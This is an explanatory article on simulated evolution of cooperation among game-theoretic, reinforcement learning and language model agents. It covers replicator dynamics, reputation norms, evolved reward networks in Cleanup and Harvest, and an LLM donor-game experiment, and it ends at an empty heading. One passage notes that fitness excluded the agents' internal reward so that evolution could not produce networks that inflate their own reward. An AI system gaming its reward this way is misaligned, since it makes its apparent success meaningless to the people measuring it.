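# Simulated evolution of cooperation among reinforcement learning and language model agents

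## What does it mean for cooperation to evolve in a simulated population?

The simulated evolution of cooperation is a method for studying whether and how competing agents come to help one another. A researcher has a population of simulated agents play a game in which each can gain at the others' expense. The agents that earn the most survive, reproduce or are imitated by the rest, and after many repetitions the researcher measures how much cooperation remains. For decades the agents were short programs with fixed rules. Recent experiments also use reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and agents run by a large language model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT.

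The theory behind the method is evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into biology in the 1970s. Classical game theory assumes that players are rational and expect each other to be rational. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that Maynard Smith and Price dropped that assumption and treated a player's payoff as its reproductive success, so that a strategy spreads when the individuals who follow it earn more.

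Tournaments between programs go back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran two in which strategies played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The winner was the simplest strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) uses a software library named after Axelrod to run the same kind of tournament between strategies that language models wrote.

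### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The donor game is one of the simplest examples. When two agents meet, one of them (the donor) can give up an amount c of a resource so that the other (the recipient) gains a larger amount b. A donor cooperates by giving and defects by keeping the resource. In a single meeting, the donor is better off by c if it defects. But if all agents donate when their turn comes, each is ahead by b − c after making one donation and receiving one. An agent that accepts donations but never makes any is a free rider.

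The arithmetic is easier if each agent acts as both donor and recipient in the same meeting. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent then earns the following.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

This is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which a player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Zúñiga Bolívar uses the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and has each pair play 1,000 rounds so that strategies can react to the other player's earlier moves.

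The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member may put something into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. With four players and a multiplier of two, each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the giver, but the group gains one unit overall. In a common resource game, the agents harvest from a stock that regrows, such as fish or pasture. Each agent earns more by taking more, but if they all do so, they can exhaust the stock.

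### When a population evolves

Evolution requires more than a repeated game. The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual must survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and parents who contribute more to later generations must tend to have offspring who do so as well (transmission). While all three hold, the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's passage perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection.

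None of the three conditions requires genes. Lewontin remarked that a population would evolve just the same if offspring resembled their parents because of culture, and he applied the conditions to things that are barely alive, such as RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme. When experimenters added a substance that slows copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0, so the mutant took over. The conditions don't rule out computer programs either.

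In a population of AI agents, several things can serve as the gene. For a reinforcement learning agent, it may be the weights of its neural network, which determine how the network responds to an input, or the reward function, which scores outcomes and so determines what the agent learns to pursue. The experimenter copies either one into a new agent with small random changes. With language model agents, the base model usually stays the same, and text passes from one agent to the next. This text may be a prompt (the instructions an agent receives before it acts) or advice that a successful agent wrote for newcomers. Variation comes from different starting texts, chance in the model's output, or a mix of base models. Selection is any rule the experimenter applies to the scores, such as keeping the better half.

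Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language model agents play the donor game over ten generations. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, they argue that the conditions for evolution (variation, transmission and selection) also hold outside the laboratory. Agents differ in their base models and prompts, information passes from older models to newer ones and between agents, and users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks well. Variation and selection are easy to accept, but transmission is harder to judge because developers deliberately redesign each new model.

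Genes pass from parent to child with few errors, whereas a cultural trait can come from anyone and change a lot as it is passed on. A language model that reads a predecessor's advice and then writes its own strategy is rewriting that advice. If the newcomer ignores the advice, Lewontin's third condition fails, and the experimenter's choice of advisers makes no difference.

### Three rules for who copies whom

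Every simulation needs a rule that turns payoffs into changes in the population. Three of them recur throughout this literature.

Replicator dynamics is an equation for the share x of the population that belongs to a given type:

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the type − average payoff in the population)

In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. Traulsen and Hauert interpret this as either genetic evolution, where individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff, or cultural evolution, where they imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. The equation describes an infinitely large population, so chance has no effect. A type that dies out never returns.

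The Moran process models a finite population in which one agent is replaced at a time. The computer picks an agent to copy, with a probability equal to its share of the population's total fitness. It then picks another agent at random, and the copy takes that agent's place. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, the intensity of selection, lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0, payoffs have no effect. At w = 0.5, an agent that earned 2 has a fitness of 1.5 and an agent that earned nothing has 0.5, so the first is three times as likely to be copied. Fitness has to stay positive, which limits w in games with negative payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times per condition with populations of twelve and recorded which type had filled the whole population at the end, an outcome biologists call fixation.

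Fermi imitation compares two agents directly. The computer draws two at random, and the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the payoff gap is what the second agent earned minus what the first earned. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed the function from statistical mechanics, where it describes particles at a given temperature. The number β sets how much payoffs matter. With equal payoffs, or with β = 0, the probability is one half. With β = 1 and a gap of 1 it is 73%, and the better-paid agent still copies the worse-paid one 27% of the time. As β grows, such mistakes disappear. This is one form of payoff-biased imitation, the general name for copying that becomes more likely the more the other agent earned.

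### Why defectors win in a mixed crowd

Suppose agents meet at random and a share x of them cooperate. With b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 2x − 1 per meeting on average and a defector earns 2x, so defectors earn 1 more whether cooperators are common or rare. Under replicator dynamics, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has fewer than 6% after five units of time.

The average payoff in this population happens to equal x, so it falls from 0.9 towards zero along with cooperation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006), which sets out the standard mathematics of the subject, uses the same payoffs in general form. Average fitness is highest in a population of only cooperators and lowest in one of only defectors, but selection drives the first towards the second. Nowak concludes that natural selection in a well-mixed population "needs help for establishing cooperation".

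Cooperation can take over a small population by luck. Suppose one cooperator is among eleven defectors, and they imitate each other by the Fermi rule, using average payoffs. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperator's strategy would have a 1 in 12 (8.3%) chance of taking over. The chance is about 4% when β = 0.1 and below two in a million when β = 1, according to the formula that Traulsen and colleagues derived. So a cooperative takeover in a small simulation is weak evidence by itself that selection favoured cooperation. To show that, takeovers have to happen more often than they would if payoffs had no influence.

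### Two ways out

Cooperation can do better if cooperators meet each other more often than chance would have it. Let a fraction r of every agent's meetings be with its own type, and let the rest be random. This r is the degree of assortment. A cooperator now earns r + (1 − r)(2x − 1) on average, and a defector earns (1 − r)2x. Subtract the second from the first and x drops out, leaving 2r − 1. For any cost and benefit the difference is rb − c, so cooperation spreads when

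rb > c

and with these numbers r has to exceed one half. Since the difference does not depend on x, cooperators can start as a tiny minority and still take over.

Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, where r is the relatedness between the giver and the receiver of help. Brothers have a relatedness of one half, so they are exactly at the threshold when b is twice c. Assortment can also arise without kinship. Agents that play mainly with neighbours who copied them tend to meet agents like themselves, and competition between groups can have a similar effect. Theorists have used the Price equation to extend the reasoning to any correlation between interacting agents.

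Reputation can also sustain cooperation through indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. This can work between strangers who never meet twice. Suppose that cooperators know a partner's reputation with probability q and refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector. Two cooperators still earn 1 each. A cooperator who meets a defector helps only when it doesn't know the defector's reputation, so it loses 1 − q on average and the defector gains 2(1 − q).

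In a population consisting almost entirely of cooperators, then, each cooperator earns 1 and a stray defector earns 2(1 − q). The defector falls behind once q exceeds one half. The general condition is

qb > c

With q = 0.8, for example, the defector earns 0.4 against the cooperators' 1.

The two conditions look alike, but the second guarantees much less. At the same q = 0.8, a single cooperator in a population of defectors loses 0.2 per meeting while the defectors around it earn zero, so defection is stable too. Cooperators pull ahead only if they initially make up more than a quarter of the population, or more than two thirds at q = 0.6. Reputation can therefore protect existing cooperation but can't start it from a single agent. Nowak finds the same algebra for direct reciprocity, in which the same two agents meet repeatedly and the probability of another meeting replaces q.

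### The free riders who always help

The reputation calculation compared defectors with cooperators who check reputations. It left out agents who help everybody, and these agents cause a problem.

An agent that takes help and gives none is a first-order free rider. An agent that helps everyone, including defectors, is a second-order free rider because it leaves punishing defectors to others. While defectors are present, agents that check reputations do better than these indiscriminate helpers, since at q = 0.8 they lose 0.2 per meeting with a defector and the indiscriminate helpers lose 1. Once the defectors are gone, everyone helps everyone and both types earn the same, so indiscriminate helpers can become more common by chance. When they exceed three eighths of the population, a new defector earns more than the cooperators.

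The way agents score each other can make this worse. The simplest system is the image score, which goes up when an agent helps and down when it refuses. An agent that refuses to help a known free rider therefore lowers its own score, and the next donor cannot tell that agent from a free rider. This gives agents a reason to keep helping free riders.

Researchers responded with norms that take into account whom the donor refused. Vallinder and Hughes report from earlier mathematical work that when reputations are either good or bad, eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable. All eight include justified punishment, under which agents must refuse help to a recipient with a bad reputation, and a donor in good standing keeps that standing when it refuses. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that one particularly strict norm emerged from selection and mutation in their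 model. Under this norm, called stern-judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping good agents or refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. An agent that helps everyone therefore loses its good reputation the first time others see it help a bad agent.

These results depend on information that real groups seldom have. Most of the calculations classify everyone as either good or bad. Nowak noted in 2006 that nobody had exactly analyzed the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and observers can disagree about the same person. He also doubted that punishment is a separate mechanism, because every evolutionary model of it up to then had relied on another mechanism, such as reputation or competition between groups.

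### Learning and selection

A simulated population can become more cooperative through learning alone, without selection. An agent learns when it changes its behaviour within its lifetime in response to its own experience. Selection changes which agents are in the population from one generation to the next. A generation is one round of play followed by the removal, copying or replacement of agents.

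Many experiments combine learning within a generation with selection between generations. A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its weights during play, and at the end of the generation the experimenter may copy the reward functions of the highest-scoring agents into new agents, which then learn from scratch. A language model agent may respond to a record of earlier rounds while its weights stay fixed, passing only its written strategy to the next generation.

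Learning and selection can also favor opposite behaviors. In a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of five, each unit a player gives returns 1.25 units to that player, so an agent that tried both options would learn that it earns more by giving. But a player that gives nothing gets the same share of the pot and keeps its unit, so it always earns 1 unit more than the players that gave. Agents that copy whoever earned more will therefore copy the player that gave nothing.

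Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Cooperation Ceiling*. It applies when agents have two options, random mutation favours neither, and every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population. Under the Moran process or Fermi imitation, the long-run average share of cooperators then cannot exceed one half, the share that mutation alone would produce if payoffs were equal. Assortment and reputation can raise cooperation above this limit because they can let cooperators earn more than defectors. Foster and colleagues also tested rules under which an agent compares its own payoff with what the other option would have earned it, or with a level it aspires to. Under these rules, cooperation in the public goods game could rise above one half.

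## Can selection make reinforcement learning agents cooperate?

Reinforcement learning agents that learn only from their own rewards usually end up defecting in a social dilemma, because defecting brings them more reward. One remedy is to change the rewards. In an experiment published in 2019, DeepMind researchers let selection, rather than a programmer, determine how much the other agents' rewards counted toward each agent's own. The agents cooperated in two simulated worlds, but only when the researchers also grouped cooperators together or gave a whole group the same reward function.

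### Why learners drift towards defection

Cross learning, a rule that dates from 1973, is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a probability for each of its actions. When an action brings a reward u, which must lie between 0 and 1, the agent raises the probability p of that action by

α × u × (1 − p)

and scales down the probabilities of its other actions to make room. The step size α determines how fast the agent learns.

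In the donor game with b = 2 and c = 1, adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 3 puts all payoffs between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2/3 and mutual defection gives each 1/3, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time and learns with α = 0.1. If its partner cooperates, the agent's probability of cooperating rises by 0.033 after it cooperates and falls by 0.05 after it defects. If its partner defects, the probability stays the same after the agent cooperates and falls by 0.017 after it defects. Cooperation is sometimes reinforced, but defection is reinforced more, so the probability of cooperating falls by an average of 0.0083 per round whatever the partner does.

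For any game, the average change in the probability of an action is

α × probability of the action × (expected reward of the action − agent's average reward)

This is the replicator equation, with the probability that one agent chooses an action in place of the share of a population that follows it. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the match becomes exact as the steps shrink. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrated it by simulating pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learners followed the replicator equation's predicted curves towards mutual defection. So cooperation can decline in a single learner as it does in a population, without any agent dying or copying another.

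Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the theorem only for vanishingly small steps and a fixed, finite stretch of time. With larger steps, luck matters more. An agent whose probability of cooperating has reached 1 never tries defection again, so it can't discover that defection has a higher payoff. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, point out that any mixture of agents frozen in this way will never change.

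In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of five, giving raises the giver's own payoff, so Cross learners would tend to learn to give. Hu and colleagues studied a population so large that an agent's contribution makes no difference to what it gets back. When a share ψ of the agents cooperate, a defector earns 1.5ψ and a cooperator earns 1.5ψ − 0.5. Cross learners that initially defected about half the time converged to defection, while Q-learning agents settled at a defection probability of about 0.7.

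A Q-learning agent estimates what each action earns and chooses the better one more often, but it keeps trying the other. Garrido-Merchán describes this exploration as the counterpart of mutation, because it pushes behaviour back towards an even mix. In the standard model, learning comes to rest when the probability of defecting is

1 / (1 + exp(−payoff gap / τ))

where the payoff gap is the extra amount that defection earns and the temperature τ sets how much the agent explores. The formula has the same shape as the Fermi rule. With a gap of 0.5, a temperature of 0.6 leaves 30% cooperation and a temperature of 0.1 leaves less than 1%. Plain Q-learning follows the model only approximately. Still, some cooperation among learning agents may be nothing more than experimentation, and it shrinks as they explore less.

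Most of this theory concerns games in which actions determine payoffs but do not change the environment. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the analysis to games in which actions also change the environment. The evidence on neural network agents that move through a simulated landscape comes from experiments.

### Cleanup and Harvest

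*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in two games that researchers still use. In both, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 block of squares around it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in an aquifer some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing beyond a critical level. Each episode starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean. Cleaning itself earns no reward, which makes Cleanup a public goods game in which agents contribute time and can free ride by waiting in the field while others clean.

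Harvest is a common resource game. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents have stripped bare never recovers. An agent that leaves the last few apples for later risks losing them to another agent.

Wang and colleagues call such games intertemporal social dilemmas because the selfish action brings an immediate reward and the damage to the group comes later. The delay makes these games harder for a learning agent than the donor game. Even an agent whose future reward depends on the apples has to connect a bare patch with something it did many steps earlier.

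Agents can also tag each other in both games. The agent that tags loses 1 point and its target loses 50, so agents could use tags to punish free riders. Each tag lowers the group's total score by the value of 51 apples.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the payoffs in a two-agent version of Harvest in which an agent can stun its rival. These are the approximate points each agent earned per step.

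| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Agent defects | 0.9 | 0.06 |

The payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but the pair earned more in total when one agent exploited the other (0.89) than when both cooperated (0.6). *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes how this leads learners to preserve the apples by shutting out competitors in a version of Harvest where a hit temporarily removes an agent from play. The agents still in play harvest what grows back. A high group total is therefore poor evidence of restraint where agents can remove each other. In Wang and colleagues' version, a tag only takes points away, so their agents could not raise the total this way.

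### A reward function that evolves

Wang and colleagues gave each agent a second source of reward:

total reward = reward from the game + u

The added term u comes from a very small neural network, called the reward network. Its input is a list f of five numbers, one for each player, that describe how well the players are doing. The agent's own number always comes first. The network has two hidden units:

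u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the five numbers, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights v₁ and v₂ then determine whether each unit's output adds to or subtracts from the agent's reward. With five players, the network has only 14 adjustable numbers, which are the genes.

Suppose the weights make u rise whenever other agents eat. An agent that cleans the aquifer still gets no apples for it, but it receives a reward when another agent eats the apples it made possible. The agent can then learn to clean through ordinary reinforcement learning. If the weights are all zero, its only reward comes from the apples it eats itself.

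The researchers tried two kinds of input. The retrospective version uses a running total of each player's recent rewards. At every step the program multiplies this total by 0.975 and adds any new reward, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The prospective version uses each player's own estimate of its future rewards.

Training ran in two loops:

- In the fast loop, agents played in 500 copies of the game at once, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted their policy networks, which choose their actions, to increase total reward. The reward network stayed fixed while an agent learned.
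- In the slow loop, a genetic algorithm compared the members of a population of 50, copied the parameters of fitter ones and mutated some of them. A mutation shifted a reward network parameter by 0.1 up or down. Learning rates evolved too.

Agents had a burn-in period of four million steps to learn under their current rewards before they could take part in evolution. Fitness was a moving average in which each new episode had a weight of one thousandth, so one lucky game had little effect.

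Fitness counted apples minus tagging penalties and excluded u, the reward network's output. Otherwise, evolution could have produced networks that output large rewards regardless of what agents did, which would have made every agent look successful.

Copies also inherited the policy network, with everything the parent had learned. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Cooperative behaviour could therefore have spread through the reward network or through the learned policy.

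### Who plays with whom

In the simplest set-up, the program drew five of the 50 agents at random for each game. Each agent had its own reward network, which the slow loop selected based on that agent's returns. Theory predicts that cooperation will fail in this set-up, because an agent whose reward network makes it clean spends time away from the apples, and the other four eat most of the apples that grow as a result. The cleaner therefore earns less than they do and leaves fewer copies of its network.

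Wang and colleagues then introduced assortment. Before each game, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. It measured cooperation in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest by how far the agent's return had fallen below the group's average. The Harvest measure is cruder because an agent that is bad at finding apples also looks cooperative.

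The other remedy was a shared reward network. The researchers split each agent into its policy network and its reward network and kept a separate population of each. For every game, the program drew five policy networks at random and gave them all the same reward network. A policy network's fitness was its own return, while a reward network's fitness was the total return of the five players. Matching stayed random, so the method did not require detecting cooperators in advance.

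All five players in a game share the same reward network, so for the genes in that network, the degree of assortment r in Hamilton's rule is 1. The condition rb > c becomes b > c, and any preference that raises the group's total can spread. A selfish reward network has no generous ones to exploit within the game, so all five players do poorly.

### What the agents achieved

In Wang and colleagues' baseline, the agents had no reward network, and their collective return settled at 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone collects apples as quickly as possible. The table gives the results for reward networks with retrospective input.

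| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | Individual, selected on own return | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| Assortative | Individual, selected on own return | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared, selected on group return | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

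In the third row, the program put cooperative agents together and copied successful policies, but this achieved nothing without a reward network. Learning probably undid what selection had gained. An agent that inherited a habit of cleaning kept learning from a reward based on its own apples, and under that reward it was always better off not cleaning. The reward network protected cooperation because learning could not change the network.

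The shared networks also performed as well as a reward function that researchers designed by hand in 2018. That function penalized agents for earning less or more than others, an approach called inequity aversion, and its designers tuned it by trying many settings. No one specified a preference for equality in the evolved reward functions.

Prospective input did worse, although with a shared reward network it still beat the baseline, with less stable training. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents must learn to predict their future rewards before a network that uses these predictions can help them, whereas past rewards are available from the start. The agents performed very well when the researchers let the learning signal pass from one agent into another's predictions, but they set this variant aside because it amounts to training the agents centrally.

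In Harvest, agents without a reward network collected apples very early in the episode, while agents with one spread their collecting out. Agents with a shared retrospective network had very equal returns and tagged each other less than agents with individual or prospective networks did, so some of their advantage came from avoiding fights that lowered returns. In Cleanup, equality was lower even in groups that did well, which makes sense because some agents can clean while others eat.

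The error bands on the published curves show variation among agents in the same population, which share ancestors and training games. The bands don't show how often a new population would evolve the same result.

### What the evolved rewards valued

The final reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights had shrunk almost to zero, so the network's output depended mostly on a single hidden unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding.

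In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, so one unit added to the agent's reward as the players' recent income rose, while the other subtracted from it. Together, two such units can make u rise with income up to a certain level and then fall. The researchers tentatively suggest that Harvest needed a more complex function to keep agents from taking too many apples. Another player's high income is a good sign for the group in Cleanup, but in Harvest it may mean that the apples are about to run out.

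The weights on the individual players took arbitrary positive values. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching, because a reward network gained nothing by treating the player in the third position differently from the one in the fourth.

### What the designers supplied

Selection found the 14 numbers. The designers supplied the conditions under which generous numbers could win.

In the assortative set-up, Wang and colleagues supplied the honest signal themselves by having the program read each agent's cleaning record directly from the game and use it to form groups. Agents couldn't fake their records or choose their partners. Biologists call a visible and reliable marker of altruism a greenbeard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a marker can't explain cooperation in all species and that the games learning agents usually play don't include one.

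With shared reward networks, the designers built in both the group-level fitness and the sharing. In nature, a trait that benefits the group at its bearer's expense has to survive competition within the group. The program prevented that competition among reward networks by giving every agent in a group the same one. Policy networks still competed on their own returns, which left some pressure towards selfishness, but cooperation persisted. The setup also differs from standard group selection because policy networks kept moving between reward networks, so no lasting groups formed. The researchers suggest a cultural interpretation, in which the reward network is a norm that spreads when the groups that hold it do well.

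No condition had five agents share a reward network with random, unselected weights. Such a control would have shown how much of the gain came from sharing a reward function and how much from selecting a good one. The comparison between individual and shared networks changes both whether agents share a network and the level at which the program measures fitness.

Every agent also knew the other players' rewards exactly, or their expected rewards in the prospective version. Wang and colleagues assumed this to separate the effects of evolution from those of signal quality, and proposed noisy or deceptive signals as a next step.

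The experiment therefore explains how a social preference can evolve once assortment or group-level selection exists, and how that preference then lets agents learn to cooperate. It leaves open how self-interested agents would come to sort themselves into groups or accept a common reward function.

### Populations that grow and shrink

The slow loop in Wang and colleagues' experiment changed the agents but kept their number constant. Other researchers have let the success of learning agents change the size of their population. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2017 simulation in which Q-learning predators had to hunt prey to survive.

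Leibo, Perolat and colleagues turned population growth into a training method in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They named it after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes cause populations to grow. Their agents belong to species and live on islands, each running its own copy of a game. All members of a species share one policy network and learn from one another's experience. If members of a species earn more on one island than the species earns on average, more of them play there in the next episode. Like the replicator equation, the update compares earnings with the average, but it also includes a term that keeps some agents on poorer islands.

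One of their games, Clamity, tests exploration. Agents start as larvae that can swim, and at any moment they can settle and grow a shell that filters food. Settling at once gives a steady reward, but much richer patches lie more than ten steps away. Agents that trained alone always settled too early, and even a bonus for curiosity didn't reliably help. On the islands, crowding pushed agents outwards until they found the rich patches, and they used the same strategy when they later played alone. Groups with a fixed size of 32 also found the patches, though less consistently. Crowding therefore explains much of the result, and letting the group size change seemed to make it more reliable.

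The other game, Allelopathy, comes closer to cooperation. Two types of shrub suppress each other's growth, and an agent earns more per shrub the longer it sticks to one type. Agents that specialise in different shrubs therefore help each other, because each removes the shrubs that suppress the other's food. Populations of four species earned more than populations of one, both in total and per agent. With only one species, a single network had to learn both specialities and how to divide them among the agents.

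In one version, the common shrub was worth at most 8 points and the rare one up to 250. Leibo and colleagues call this version a social dilemma because one speciality earns much more than the other, but both do better when the other is present. But agents help each other only as a by-product of eating their own food, whereas a donor in the donor game or a cleaner in Cleanup gives up reward to benefit others.

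The selection is also weaker than the name suggests. To limit computation, the researchers kept the total at 960 agents, divided equally among the species. A successful species could move to better islands but never replace another species. Leibo and colleagues describe the process as a model of migration. Their results concern exploration and the division of labour, and don't show altruists outcompeting free riders.

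### Selecting norms

Later work applied evolution to the rules of the group instead of to the agents. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) studied groups whose members learn which role to take, such as farmer, hunter or soldier. Some roles are vital to the group but bring little reward, so self-interested learners avoid them.

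The group has a table of sanctions with one row and one column for each role. An entry might require farmers to reward hunters by a certain amount or soldiers to punish farmers. At every step, members choose the roles they expect to give them the highest payoff, though they occasionally try others. After receiving their payoffs, they reward or punish each other according to the table, then learn from their payoffs after these sanctions.

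The table evolves on a slower timescale. The program starts with random sanctions, changes a few entries and lets the group learn under the new table. It keeps the new version if this has a higher score:

average payoff of the group − λ × number of rules in the table

The penalty for complexity, set by λ, represents the difficulty of teaching complicated norms to newcomers. The evolved tables made members pay others to take on useful but unattractive roles. Groups with these norms earned more than groups of purely self-interested or purely altruistic learners.

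As with the shared reward networks, individuals learn from their own payoffs, and the program selects a common component based on the group's success. But here the incentive comes from other agents instead of a term inside each agent's reward function. This raises the problem of second-order free riders, who would leave the burden of sanctioning to others. Yaman and colleagues avoid this problem by giving members no choice about whether to apply sanctions. They assume that a further norm requires everyone to take part.

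The model also contains only one group. The researchers test one altered norm at a time against the current one, so no groups compete and no free riders migrate between them. They interpret the process as cultural group selection and acknowledge that this interpretation assumes groups are separate enough for selection between them to outweigh selection within them. They demonstrate that norms which solve the problem exist and that a simple search can find them.

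### What has followed

Researchers still use Cleanup and Harvest to test newer agents. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments for learning agents, includes three versions of the harvesting game. In one, all agents can reach all the apples, and in another, the apples are in two rooms with a single entrance each. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that methods that relied heavily on individual rewards again did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. The paper's own method changes the learning step itself, and in Harvest it brought four agents to similar returns even though two of them started farther from the apples.

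Several recent projects write the social preference by hand, whereas Wang and colleagues evolved it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds altruism and fairness into the returns that the agents learn from. One of its tests is a harder form of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. This approach avoids the computation needed to evolve a population, but the designers have to know in advance which preference suits the game. The different reward networks that evolved for Cleanup and Harvest suggest that one formula may not suit both.

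*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own rewards from its observations. It then applies this model to another agent's observations to estimate how well that agent is doing. The first agent's reward includes a social term based on this estimate. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents that receive the others' true rewards. With the estimation method, an agent still needs access to the others' observations, and its estimates can be wrong if the others find different things rewarding.

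## Do language model agents pass cooperation on from one generation to the next?

Language model agents can inherit written advice, whereas the agents in Cleanup and Harvest inherited numbers, such as the weights of a network. In an experiment that Vallinder and Hughes published in December 2024, agents played the donor game, the richer half survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. It changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and shrank among GPT-4o agents.

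### One generation

A run starts with twelve agents, all using the same base model. Each agent is told the rules of the game, that its goal is to finish with as many units as possible, and that the best-performing half will survive. It reasons step by step about what might work and then writes its strategy in one sentence. The model's output is partly random, so the agents write different strategies.

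Each agent then gets 10 units and plays 12 rounds. In every round, the program pairs the agents and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor can give up any share of its units, and the recipient gains twice that amount. The roles swap in the next round. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be, so they can't plan to keep everything in the last one.

Before deciding, a donor sees its own strategy, how many units both players hold and a record of past donations. If the recipient is agent A, the donor learns what share of its units A gave in the previous round, and to whom. If A gave to B, the donor also learns what B gave in the round before that, and if B gave to C, what C gave one round earlier. The donor therefore sees at most three donations, only one of them by A.

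Vallinder and Hughes chose this chain because it was the least information agents needed to practise justified punishment. If A gave B almost nothing, the donor can check whether B had been stingy earlier. A full history of everyone's donations would have been more informative, but the models they tried informally couldn't use it.

They also state that no agent meets a former partner, so cooperation has to depend on reputation and not on returned favours. This can't be literally true, because each agent has only six possible partners over 12 rounds. Roles alternate, so the six agents that donate in odd rounds only meet the six that donate in even rounds. At best, the schedule can prevent an agent from giving to the same recipient twice. Returning favours would still be difficult, because the donation prompt doesn't include the two agents' past dealings with each other.

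After the game, the program keeps the six agents with the most units and removes the others. Six newcomers each receive the strategies and scores of all six survivors, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. Survivors and newcomers then play the next game together.

To be selected, an agent must rank in the top half of its own population. When a donor gives x units, a rival in that population receives 2x, so generosity lowers the donor's rank unless later donors reward it.

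### What full cooperation would earn

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average number of units agents hold at the end. The maximum is 30,720, which agents reach if every donor gives everything. In that case, half the agents hold 30 units after round 1 (their own 10 plus twice the donor's 10) and the other half hold nothing. In round 2, the agents with 30 units give them all away, and their recipients hold 60. The amount doubles each round and reaches 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 after round 12. Only half the agents hold that much and the rest hold nothing, so the average is 30,720.

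All twelve agents behave identically in this example, but only the recipients of the last round would survive. To prevent this, each generation plays the game twice, so every agent is a final-round recipient once. The program then selects survivors by their average score.

Donations compound, so moderate differences in generosity become large differences in final resources. If all agents give the same share of their units every round, the rules produce these averages.

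| Share given in each round | Average units after round 12 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising the share from 50% to 75% multiplies the final average by almost nine, so a model that scores ten times as high as another is more generous, but far less than ten times as generous.

### Three models, fifteen runs

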